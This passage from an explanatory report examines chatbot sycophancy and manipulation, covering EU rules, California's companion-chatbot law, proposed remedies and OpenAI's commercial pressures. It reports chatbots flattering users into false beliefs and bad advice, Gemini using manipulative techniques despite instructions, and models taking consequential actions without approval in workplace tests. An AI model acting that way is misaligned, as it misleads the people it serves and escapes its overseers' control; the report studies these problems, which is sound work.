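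Akbulut and colleagues note that harms too small to count as significant for any one person may add up to a large harm to society. They therefore test for smaller effects than the Act requires, and for manipulative techniques even when these fail. The Act protects groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might try to add up the harm from a slight bias across millions of conversations, though it would first have to detect the bias.

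The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with the risk before any harm occurs. Developers of the most capable models who sign it commit to assessing several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, so in Europe OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework leaves out. The tests are again the weakness, because a company could choose one on which its model does well.

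California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of chatbots that can sustain a social relationship to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

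The law would do little about false beliefs or bad advice. The users in the delusional chat logs generally knew they were talking to an AI but came to believe it was conscious. Disclosure also gave little protection in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to train on users' longer-term satisfaction. This might penalise advice that people came to regret, but it would do little about false beliefs that they still held. To correct those, the reward would have to depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a user's restaurant was making money. Collecting such facts is slow and intrusive, and no published trial has yet shown that training a chatbot on them reduces manipulation.

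Replacing users' judgement with experts' has better support. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted decreased by 65% to 80%. The company set the standard and measured the result itself, but an improvement that large is probably real. Experts can write a standard for crises they recognise, but they would find it harder to write one for a slight bias in ordinary advice.

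Instructing a model not to simply agree with users takes little time or money, and it changes the model's behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues produced both the neutral and the sycophantic versions of their chatbot by giving the same GPT-4o different instructions. But an instruction may leave much of a tendency in place. In the DeepMind trial, Gemini still used some manipulative techniques despite instructions not to deceive.

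In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when the company told it to ask for approval before consequential actions. GPT-6 Astra, which had better training, had a rate of 3.4% without the instructions and 3.0% with them. If training also works better than instructions for advice, a developer should treat instructions as a stopgap while it retrains the model.

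The evidence for limiting memory is mixed. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user, but in a trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had almost no effect on attachment. A chatbot with no memory of past conversations also couldn't detect that the same person has asked about the same conspiracy every night for a month. It may be better to give safety systems access to the history but hide the user's opinions from the model when it answers factual questions, though nobody has tested this on real users.

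OpenAI now lets people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This is a flawed remedy for sycophancy because the people most at risk may choose the version that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues' participants could compare all three versions, just over half chose the one that agreed with them. Letting people choose would be safer if they could change only the chatbot's tone. A friendly chatbot can still tell a man that the rent will bankrupt him, and Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots were about as helpful as their cold ones.

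### The commercial pull

OpenAI made its October 2025 safety update under pressure to grow. In the "Code Orange" message that accompanied the target of 5% more daily users, Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to its Slack. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

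The target did not require flattery, since people also return to a chatbot that is faster or makes fewer mistakes. But a product team under a deadline will favour whatever increases how often people return, and users had come back more often to HH.

Daily use is also far easier to act on than harm. With 800 million weekly users, OpenAI could give a new version to 1% of them and compare them with another 1%. Within days, it could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the share who return. Harms take longer to develop, and the company has to decide to look for them, so when a release decision is due, it may have figures only on use.

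OpenAI once gave up business over this kind of risk. In 2020 its researchers became concerned that users of Replika, a companion app that ran on its technology, were becoming dependent on the app. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By late 2025, OpenAI was preparing to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

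Lawsuits and the 42-state investigation discourage flattery, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite its supporters. But a company that makes its chatbot more candid still risks losing some users to a competitor that does not. A rule that bound every company would remove that disadvantage, but neither the European ban nor the Californian law limits ordinary flattery.
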